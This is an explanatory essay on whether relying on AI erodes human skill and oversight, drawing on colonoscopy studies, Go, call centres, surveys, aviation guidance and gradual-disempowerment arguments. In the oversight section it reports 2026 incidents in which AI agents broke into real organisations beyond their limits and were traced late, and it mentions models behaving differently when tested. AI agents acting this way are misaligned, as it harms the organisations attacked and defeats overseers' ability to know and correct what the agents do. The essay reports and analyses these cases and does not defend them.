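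Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suspects that a heavier workload left the doctors more tired or short of time. That may be so, but the count of examinations includes only diagnostic ones. Screening examinations had stopped, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall. A change in the patients is a more serious possibility, because people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

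Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls this a major concern. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median age of 59, down from 62), which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The detection rate still fell after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both differences. But they adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60, and in more than a third of cases they did not know why the patient had come.

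On days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 25.3% of 734 examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. An earlier randomised trial found that this system raised detection by about a fifth. If the mix of patients had stayed the same and the AI had added a fifth to the doctors' old rate, they would have reached about 34%. So something lowered detection on days with and without AI. Perhaps the patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the AI caused none of the decline, or perhaps the doctors had begun to search less carefully whether or not the AI was on.

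Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, from the same figures, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in those trials also used it on some days and so did worse than usual on days without it. Zhou replies that nobody can tell whether this is true without checking each trial to see if the doctors working without AI had used it before.

Critics also point out that the records did not include withdrawal times. A doctor searches the bowel mainly while slowly pulling the instrument out, and one who hurries misses more. If the doctors were hurrying, they could have picked up the habit from working with AI or had more patients to get through. Either way, they would still have been able to recognize an adenoma.

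*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection, that the secondary outcomes did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, almost as much as the detection rate, which fell by 21%. The fall in the number of adenomas could more easily be due to chance only because that number varies so much from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, are better evidence for the critics because their figures did not change at all, but those figures are based on only about 90 growths. If the doctors were missing only small adenomas, the harm to patients was probably small.

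### Lost skill or lost attention

Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking growths. In a letter to the journal, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov took this to mean that doctors start looking for the AI's marks instead of growths.

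This resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and his co-authors produced within twenty minutes in a flight simulation, except that here it would have carried over to days without the machine. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a kinder explanation in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They think doctors with a reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on other parts of the job, such as exposing hard-to-see parts of the bowel wall. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. This shift in effort would explain a lower detection rate without AI, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else.

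The Polish researchers have become more cautious. Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the size of the fall, across several centres and most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their December 2025 reply to the letters, printed alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, they and their colleague Yuichi Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for clinical studies to determine whether the effect is real.

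### Norway, Japan and Kraków

Mori also worked on the closest thing to a replication so far. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. (Polyps include adenomas and other growths.)

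| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. Three found more polyps and three found fewer. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. They seemed to keep part of the gain after its removal, but mainly because those who found the most polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, almost none of the gain remained. As a group, these doctors had not lost skill or learned anything measurable from the AI.

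Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. The Polish effect may have been real but temporary. If a few weeks of ordinary work would have restored the doctors' performance, they had not lost a skill in the usual sense. Their patients on the days without AI would still have been worse off.

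The Norwegian results are less reassuring than they first appear. AI did not help the experienced doctors while they had it, possibly because they paid it little attention. Some of the doctors found its sound signal particularly disturbing. Doctors who ignore an AI assistant keep practising their skills, so they would not get worse when it is removed. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, the ones the Polish doctors seem to have missed. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, including one who did only 14.

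Doctors at a hospital in Japan alternated between working with and without AI, as doctors in Poland did, and got no worse. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked detection there for three years, and *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Those who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the AI was installed kept improving in the rooms without it. The others stayed about the same.

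Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve a good deal in three years anyway. AI could have slowed their improvement without stopping it, and the study had no comparison group of doctors working without AI. The patients may also have differed between rooms. The researchers matched them on known characteristics, yet doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the equally large group examined with it. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this gap to differences that the matching missed. That is plausible, since the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across and doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them, but it would also mean that the matching did not make the two groups alike.

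There is a little evidence on beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors did better, the opposite of what never-skilling would predict. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented people in the AI-trained group could have produced the difference.

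*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of cancer detection, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. The studies may agree more than that suggests, because a temporary lapse among doctors who rely on the AI would show up in the Polish results but not in the Norwegian ones. The Japanese results fit this explanation less well. A long randomised trial that tested doctors immediately after AI use and again a few weeks later could settle the question, but nobody seems to have run one.

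### Call-centre workers during an outage

Some people get better at working alone after they have used AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. An AI assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most.

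The assistant sometimes failed without warning and stopped making suggestions, which provided an accidental test of how agents performed without it. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

The agents received answers all day and learned from them, so taking answers from a machine does not always prevent learning. In most of the randomised trials, however, people who asked AI for answers did worse on their own afterwards. Several features of the agents' job may explain the difference. The assistant was trained on the company's chats to suggest what its best agents tended to say, so new agents saw good examples of the work they were trying to master. They had to decide whether each suggestion fitted, and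 could tell from the customer's next message whether it had. The same problems also came up repeatedly, whereas the Turkish pupils met each type of maths problem in a single session.

The evidence is too narrow to support the general claim that AI teaches people their jobs. It concerns how long chats took, so it does not show that the agents gave better advice during outages. It is also weak evidence about whether experts lose skill, because most of the learning was among agents who had much left to learn. The best agents gained little speed from the assistant, and the quality of their work declined slightly while they used it.

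### Go players

Professional players of the board game Go were already experts when machines overtook them. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and within a few years any professional could study with a program stronger than any human.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of human play rose significantly after strong Go programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before, and these new moves were better than those of earlier years.

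All professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no group of players without AI for comparison. Players who copy a program's usual openings will also score well when the same program evaluates their moves. But the programs beat the best humans, so a player who has learned the programs' openings has probably learned something useful.

Go professionals study with AI between games and then play without it, so it takes away none of their practice. Each tournament tests their unaided play with their income at stake, and if they have misunderstood the program's advice, they soon find out by losing. The Polish doctors had none of these safeguards. Their AI did part of the searching while they worked and marked the screen without giving a reason, and a doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out.

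These conditions are unusual at work. Employers generally buy AI so that people will do less of a task themselves, while a Go player would gain nothing from having a machine play his matches. The Go records show that the presence of a superior machine does not make experts worse, but they are poor evidence about experts who let a machine do their work.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Beginners can learn from AI at work only if someone hires them. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have been tracking young Americans' employment through payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many employers. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, which include programming and customer service, was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

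Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, since both involve working with text or code on a computer. Juniors are harder to train from a distance. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, and that this advantage disappeared when the offices closed in the pandemic. A firm whose senior staff now work from home might reasonably decide to hire people who already know the job, even if AI played no part in the decision.

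Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had considered remote work in the first version of their study, in 2025. They found that young workers had also lost ground in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, which suggests that remote work is not the whole explanation. The gap began to open in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but interest rates were also rising then and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. AI is probably part of the cause, but it is hard to say how large a part because payroll records do not show why a firm left a post unfilled.

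Even if AI caused the entire gap, this would be only indirect evidence of never-skilling. Payroll records count jobs, as the nineteenth-century census did, and nobody tested what these young people could do. Someone who fails to get a programming job at 23 may learn the trade elsewhere, get the same job at 27, or take up work that teaches her something more useful. Never-skilling would follow only if junior jobs were the main place where people learn the skill and nobody else trained the people these firms stopped hiring.

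Juniors who do find work may also learn less than their predecessors. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, observes that AI lets senior engineers work faster but can undermine younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. As in Ide's model, payroll records would not show this loss.

### What workers say

Many professionals believe that they or their colleagues are losing skills. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* found that 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling through over-reliance on AI. The figures, which Scientific American and others reported in 2026, do not show how many had noticed any deskilling.

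The polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses over four days in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). They came from online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, so even a high response rate would not make them typical of their professions. With groups this small, the difference between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance. The survey's definition of deskilling also combined two of the four claims. It covered both a decline in skills and a declining ability to spot the AI's inaccuracies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026).

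The same survey found that 68% of patients were worried about deskilling, almost as high a share as among nurses, although patients can hardly tell whether their doctor's skills have declined. That suggests the question measures how people feel about AI more than what they have seen at work. Wolters Kluwer also sells software to hospitals, including AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in what clinicians worry about and what they think would help.

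The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has less of a commercial interest. Its survey found that more than 80% of physicians now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* adds that 88% were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills to AI. That is a low threshold, and the more informative figure is the 70% who were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about the skills of medical students and residents. Experienced doctors supervise these trainees and may see things that an exam would miss, though older professionals have often thought poorly of the young. Doctors can have these concerns and still find AI useful, since 76% said it improved their ability to care for patients.

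In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hank Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 specific examples of what they had used it for. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Respondents also said their work had shifted from solving problems to gathering the AI's responses and fitting them together.

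The survey provides useful evidence about how people work with AI, but very little about lost skill. A person may think less about an email because she has lost the habit of thinking, or because the email is routine and the AI has always handled such emails well. The survey asked people how much effort they remembered making. Lee told Communications of the ACM that confidence in AI could plausibly lower *perceived* effort, and the data support little more than that. Microsoft sells AI assistants, but this result did not serve its commercial interest.

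### A small study over six months

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed people at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. In each round, people said whether they would use ChatGPT on four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, and whether they could prove the answers correct. On the hardest problem, people were right 48% of the time, but their belief that they were right was about 35 percentage points higher.

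That gap is worrying, but it has little to do with losing skill over time. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, which shows only that participants did worse on harder problems. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers recruited through mailing lists, classes and laboratory work. Some left between rounds and others joined, so differences between rounds may reflect who took part. The accuracy figures may even come from different rounds, since the first three percentages exactly fit a group of 21, while the fourth fits 23. The study had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests. Its researchers call it a pilot and make no causal claims.

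### Feeling faster

People can misjudge whether AI saves them time, even when they could have timed the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed.

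The slowdown, measured in 16 programmers using the tools of early 2025, is now out of date. METR started a larger version of the experiment that August. In February 2026, it reported that programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Either result could be due to chance. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had left out the tasks they most wanted to use AI for.

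So programmers who say today that AI makes them faster may well be right. But the first trial is still evidence that skilled people can misjudge their speed on work they have just finished, in that case by about 39 percentage points. Skill is harder to judge than speed, because people who always have AI available never see how they would have done without it. They could therefore overestimate or underestimate their own skill. The worry that physicians reported to Ipsos may be a poor guide to how much skill each of them has lost. By contrast, Ebbatson's pilots, most of whom thought automation had made their flying worse, had some basis for comparison because they occasionally had to fly without it.

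Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, even though METR was paying them $50 an hour. These experienced programmers had done such work by hand for years and presumably still could, so their reluctance is weak evidence of lost skill. Nor does it amount to dependence if working without AI would only take them more time and patience. But it makes skill decay harder to study, because the people who rely on AI most may be the least willing to take a test without it.

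## From lost skill to lost control of technical systems

A programmer who won't work without AI may have lost some skill, but her employer still decides what the software does and when to switch it off. Her lost skill can lead to a loss of control, for the firm or for society, only if something else goes wrong. The people who approve the machine's work may be unable to judge it, or an organisation may have nobody left who can take over when the machine stops. Institutions may also run so well without human work that they no longer have to respond to what people want, which could happen even if nobody had lost any skill.

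### Approving work that nobody can judge

One of the earliest scientific arguments that people will fail to oversee machines is about speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but argued that they might take years, by which time the machine would have finished. He was answering the view that a man-made machine must always remain open to human correction. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

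Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. The patient's muscles may work perfectly, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. An overseer with a working off switch is in much the same state if he doesn't know when to use it. Nobody in this argument has lost a skill, but lost skill would make the factory owner's problem worse, because someone who understands less takes longer to see that anything is wrong.

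Programmers now face this problem every day. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code (code accepted into the company's shared software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI coding tools and measured these shares themselves. The figures are also a better measure of how much code AI writes than of how many decisions it makes. An engineer may specify a piece of software in detail and let AI write every line, but someone still has to check the code.

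In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose output had doubled, and found that review had become the bottleneck. As an invented example, suppose a team used to write 100 changes a week and spend 50 hours reviewing them, or half an hour on each. If it now writes 200, it must either find another 50 hours or cut each review to 15 minutes. A review queue is reassuring in one way, because people are still reading the code before they accept it, but a firm gets into trouble when it shortens the queue by reading less.

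*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people come to read less. An AI agent carries out many steps by itself and asks its user to approve some of them. Users who approve one request after another stop paying attention to the requests. Experienced developers also take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assuming that code which passes its tests is correct. Some use an agent to write in a programming language that is new to them, so they approve work they could not have done themselves. They may be unable to judge the output, but this is not a loss of skill, since they never had it.

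Mitchell and colleagues also claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it, but the evidence for this is weaker. They rely partly on workers' own accounts and on Kosmyna's recordings of brain activity, which did not measure skill. A reviewer who is tired of clicking "approve" may only need rest and may not have lost any skill.

Mitchell and colleagues' most original worry is about training. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and many judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of the results. If tired reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer will find these even harder to check. Each step in this feedback loop is plausible, but they describe the loop only as a possibility and do not measure it.

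Reviewers can also let errors through when they are able to correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Missed errors therefore don't prove that reviewers have lost their skill, because the reviewers may be busy or trust AI too much.

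A firm also cannot assume that having a person review a machine's work will make the result better or safer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and concludes that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Most of those experiments used simple systems that predate today's AI models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

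The 2026 cases in which AI agents acted outside their limits fit Wiener's argument better than the one about lost skill. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, its agents probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Anadolu Agency reported another late discovery at the end of July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

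People at both companies learned late what their agents had done. That does not by itself show skill decay, because nobody has compared these engineers' current skills with their earlier ones. METR found that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, more than even the most practised team could have read as they were sent. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew what they had done, so, like Wiener's patient, it had still been able to act but had lacked the information.

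### Nobody left to take over

The accountants at AccComp could not manage without their old software until its maker lent them experts. Something similar could happen to a firm that lets AI write and repair its billing system for five years. Its programmers can wait if the AI service fails for an afternoon, but if the supplier withdraws the service or raises the price tenfold, the firm needs people who know why the billing system works as it does, and there may never have been any. The firm would then have to pay whatever the supplier asked, and would have lost some control over its business to another company rather than to a machine.

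There is very little evidence on how AI outages affect organisations. The best comes from the call-centre agents who kept their speed when their AI assistant failed. But they had still been handling every chat themselves, so their experience is a poor guide to a firm whose staff have handed the whole job to AI. A short outage is also a weak test of whether staff can work without AI, because most offices can put off a day's work even if their staff can't do it unaided.

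If its AI fails, a firm can switch to a rival, provided there are enough rivals and they don't fail together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that surveyed 272 experts, includes a comment from one who imagined people delegating more and more of their decisions to the tools of the two leading AI companies. In this scenario, people would become worse at thinking critically, and the companies' owners would gain influence. Marx made a similar complaint about factory owners. If one of two suppliers failed, half the economy might need human experts in the same week, so a firm that had planned to hire some in an emergency would have to compete for them.

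Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible*, applies the argument to a whole civilisation. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived. They did so because civilisation would otherwise have collapsed, and schools and prizes developed to reward the effort. If machines remove the need to learn, Russell thinks this whole system might decay very rapidly unless people act to preserve it. He calls the result enfeeblement and recommends "The Machine Stops" as a good exploration of it.

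Enfeeblement would mostly be never-skilling, because the children would not have learned the skills in the first place. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, connects it to control in his summary of Russell's book, where he says that children who never expect to need a job may not become sharp and informed enough to work out what they want the machines to do. That would be worse than being unable to repair a machine, because even a perfectly obedient machine needs sensible instructions.

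Russell's evidence is thin. He argues that curiosity comes from culture and is not natural, citing children who grew up in the wild and never learned to speak. Even if that is right, it shows only that people need teaching, not that they would stop teaching one another once the economic reason had gone. Go players still study a game that machines play better, and plenty of adults learn the piano with no hope of being paid for it. But it is harder to believe that most teenagers would learn algebra without an economic reason.

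Russell thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, much as a parent eventually makes a child tie his own shoelaces. But the company that sold it would have to compete with companies whose machines don't refuse.

### Institutions that can do without people

People could also lose control without losing any skills. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and shopping, but more because institutions cannot work without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

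If AI did most of this work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. A government with enough oil has little need to tax its citizens, so they have less say in what it does, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Unlike any oil state so far, it could also use AI to staff its offices and much of its police. In Forster's story, Kuno sees this danger when he says of the Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". Solove, in *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster’s “The Machine Stops”*, quotes the passage as a description of AI today. That is premature, since no government can yet do without its people.

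In this argument, skill can be lost through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. When a job looks likely to be automated, firms and individuals have less reason to train for it. Suppose a student decides against radiology because she expects AI to read the scans. This is never-skilling, even though she has not used the AI. If enough students do the same, hospitals will one day have too few radiologists and will have to buy the AI, even if it is worse than the students had expected. Their expectation would then have helped cause the automation they predicted.

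Some obvious remedies might replace one problem with another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, nobody would need to go hungry, but people would depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need them for its revenue. If a country insisted on human officials and officers, it might fall behind rivals that did not. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

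They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the other, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The milder outcome would leave people about as comfortable as the contented Erewhonians in Butler's novel, and readers who did not mind that prospect there may not mind it here.

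Norway weakens the comparison with oil states. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a government's financial independence from its citizens. On the other side, Kulveit and colleagues say that South Korea and Taiwan needed educated citizens even under autocratic rule, and that this helped make them democracies after two generations. But a few selected countries cannot settle how much of people's political influence comes from being needed.

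Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that in gradual scenarios like this one, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the feedback in them speeds up the decline. But people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose control to machines might organise and fight over AI well before it could replace them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from it as well as from the technology itself.

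Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opponents is incomplete. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička also shows only that events could turn out differently, not that the opponents would win. Strikes hurt employers who need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. If they are right, people would have the most power to resist early on, when it would be hardest to prove that resistance was necessary.

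Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, whom Solove also quotes, think institutions that leave moral choices to AI will become rigid and unable to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about nearly the opposite problem, institutions that work very well but serve purposes that are no longer ours.

None of this has happened yet on the scale these writers describe. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it "highly speculative" that individual losses could add up to harm across society, and says there are no good methods for detecting such harm. Its evidence on individual losses is also modest, relying on the disputed Polish colonoscopy study and a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI rated their own critical thinking lower. One anonymous participant in the study of 272 experts kept their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10%, partly because of gradual disempowerment,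 and halved it if governments and companies took practical precautions. This is one person's judgement, and nobody has a method that would produce a better estimate.

### Control without craft skill

The strongest counterargument is that people have rarely needed to be able to do a job in order to control it. A health minister cannot take out an appendix, and the head of an airline may never have flown a plane. They rely on inspections, accounts, test results and second opinions. Software is especially easy to control this way, because a firm can run thousands of tests on it overnight and have one AI read every line another wrote. Checking by machine is also the only convincing answer to Wiener's problem of speed. On this view, a society needs a few people who can design good checks, and everyone else can lose the old skills.

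This works well where a result is easy to check but hard to produce, and less well where somebody has to know what to look for. Some of the accountants at AccComp could not have written a test for the missing depreciation differences, because they didn't know that the differences had to be allocated. The developers who trusted any code that passed its tests had the same problem, since a test covers only what its author thought of. If an AI writes both the code and the tests, it may leave the same thing out of both.

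Testing the AI itself has problems too. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI models are increasingly likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently than they would in use. It also finds limited evidence that developers' current ways of managing risk work in the real world. A second AI helps only if it does not share the first one's blind spots, and to find that out, someone with enough skill to disagree with its verdicts has to examine a sample of them. Checking a sample still takes far fewer skilled people than doing all the work by hand, so a weaker version of the reply holds, in which society could let most people forget a skill as long as it made sure that some people kept it.

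The owners of critical systems may not make sure of this themselves, even though they would lose a fortune if the systems failed. Airlines do pay to have their pilots checked, and nineteenth-century factories employed mechanics. But owners pay only for dangers they can see, and AccComp's managers saw none for seven years. An expert who rarely has to step in also looks like an easy saving to anyone cutting costs.

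AI companies seem to pay little attention to the problem. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents for seven families of AI models, published from 2022 to 2025, and found little about deskilling. Among about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, only ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. These counts came from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which would have missed a paper that discussed the same problem under another name, such as "oversight". Even so, the neglect is plausible. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers or that are easy to spot in a model's output, and lost skill is hard to spot there.

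If firms are turning their experts into checkers, employment figures should eventually show it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds good experimental reasons for people to move from doing the work to specifying and checking it, but reports that this change is barely visible in labour-market data so far. It may be too early for the change to appear there.

Optimists also expect people to adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for its user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out. They add that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. That may be true of this year's agents, but it is a guess about people who have had ten years of practice.

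A more radical reply is that people will not need to oversee AI once developers have made it reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown how to do this, and that laws and safety rules require human oversight now. Kulveit and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that a government could stop caring about its citizens because it no longer needed them, even if all its AI systems did exactly what officials asked. Reliable AI would make reviewers' loss of skill matter much less, but it would not give people back their influence.

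Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, take a middle position. They blame careless delegation for the danger, and point out that people have always handed mental work to tools and reorganised their thinking around them. They would have AI find patterns and combine information, while people set the goals and make the judgements that depend on values. AI systems would also have to give reasons for their answers and indicate how uncertain those answers are. This division of labour is sensible as long as people remain good at judging. The people who review AI's work today mostly learned to judge it by doing such work themselves, and it is not yet clear how their successors will learn if machines have always done it.

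## Tested ways of keeping skill

Researchers have tested few ways of keeping people skilled, and most of the tests measured attention rather than whether people keep an ability over the years. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American in June 2026 that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Hospitals and firms still have to choose among the options, and some have much more evidence than others.

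### Handing the work back for a while

If people stop watching a machine because it seems to work without them, one remedy is to have them do its job now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. One group took over the engine monitoring from the automated routine for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then gave it back. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures had to take over. Everyone else left the routine on throughout.

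All the groups noticed few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that used the scheme noticed significantly more, even though the automation was on again. The second group's result suggests that an employer could limit the cost by reserving manual work for people whose attention has slipped.

A ten-minute turn is short, but participants had at most 40 minutes left afterwards, so the experiment cannot show how often an operator would need another. The turn is also a remedy for complacency, not for skill decay. A later review, *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, cites this experiment among several as evidence that moving tasks between people and machines maintains skills, but the experiment was far too short to test that.

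### Flying by hand

Airlines need their pilots to stay in practice for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, wants some of that practice to happen on ordinary flights. Its 2017 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. The captain should decide each time whether the weather, the traffic and the crew's condition allow it.

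The alert sets no minimum amount of practice and advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That is sensible, because the studies of European pilots showed that recent practice matters but did not establish how much is enough.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats the advice at greater length. It recommends that airlines support pilots on flights with relief crews, who may get few turns at the controls, and plan how pilots will regain their skill after an absence. This advice is not binding, but a 2013 FAA rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, requires more manual handling in airline training. US airlines now have to train pilots to recover from a stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, both of which the crew of Air France 447 needed to do.

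European regulators are more cautious about practising with passengers on board. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), accepts that constant automation does nothing to maintain manual skill. But automation makes routine flying more precise and leaves crews more attention for monitoring, so EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots should fly without it. The tail strike at East Midlands shows why such care is needed. EASA does not think the problem is serious enough to justify a compulsory directive.

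There seems to be no direct evidence that the guidance has helped pilots keep their skills. The FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* proposed asking American airlines how they had responded to the agency's 2017 alert, but their answers would not measure how well their pilots flew. *Flying the Needles*, the study in which long-haul pilots flew less accurately, recommends moving them to short routes more often or giving them extra manual training, but it did not test either remedy.

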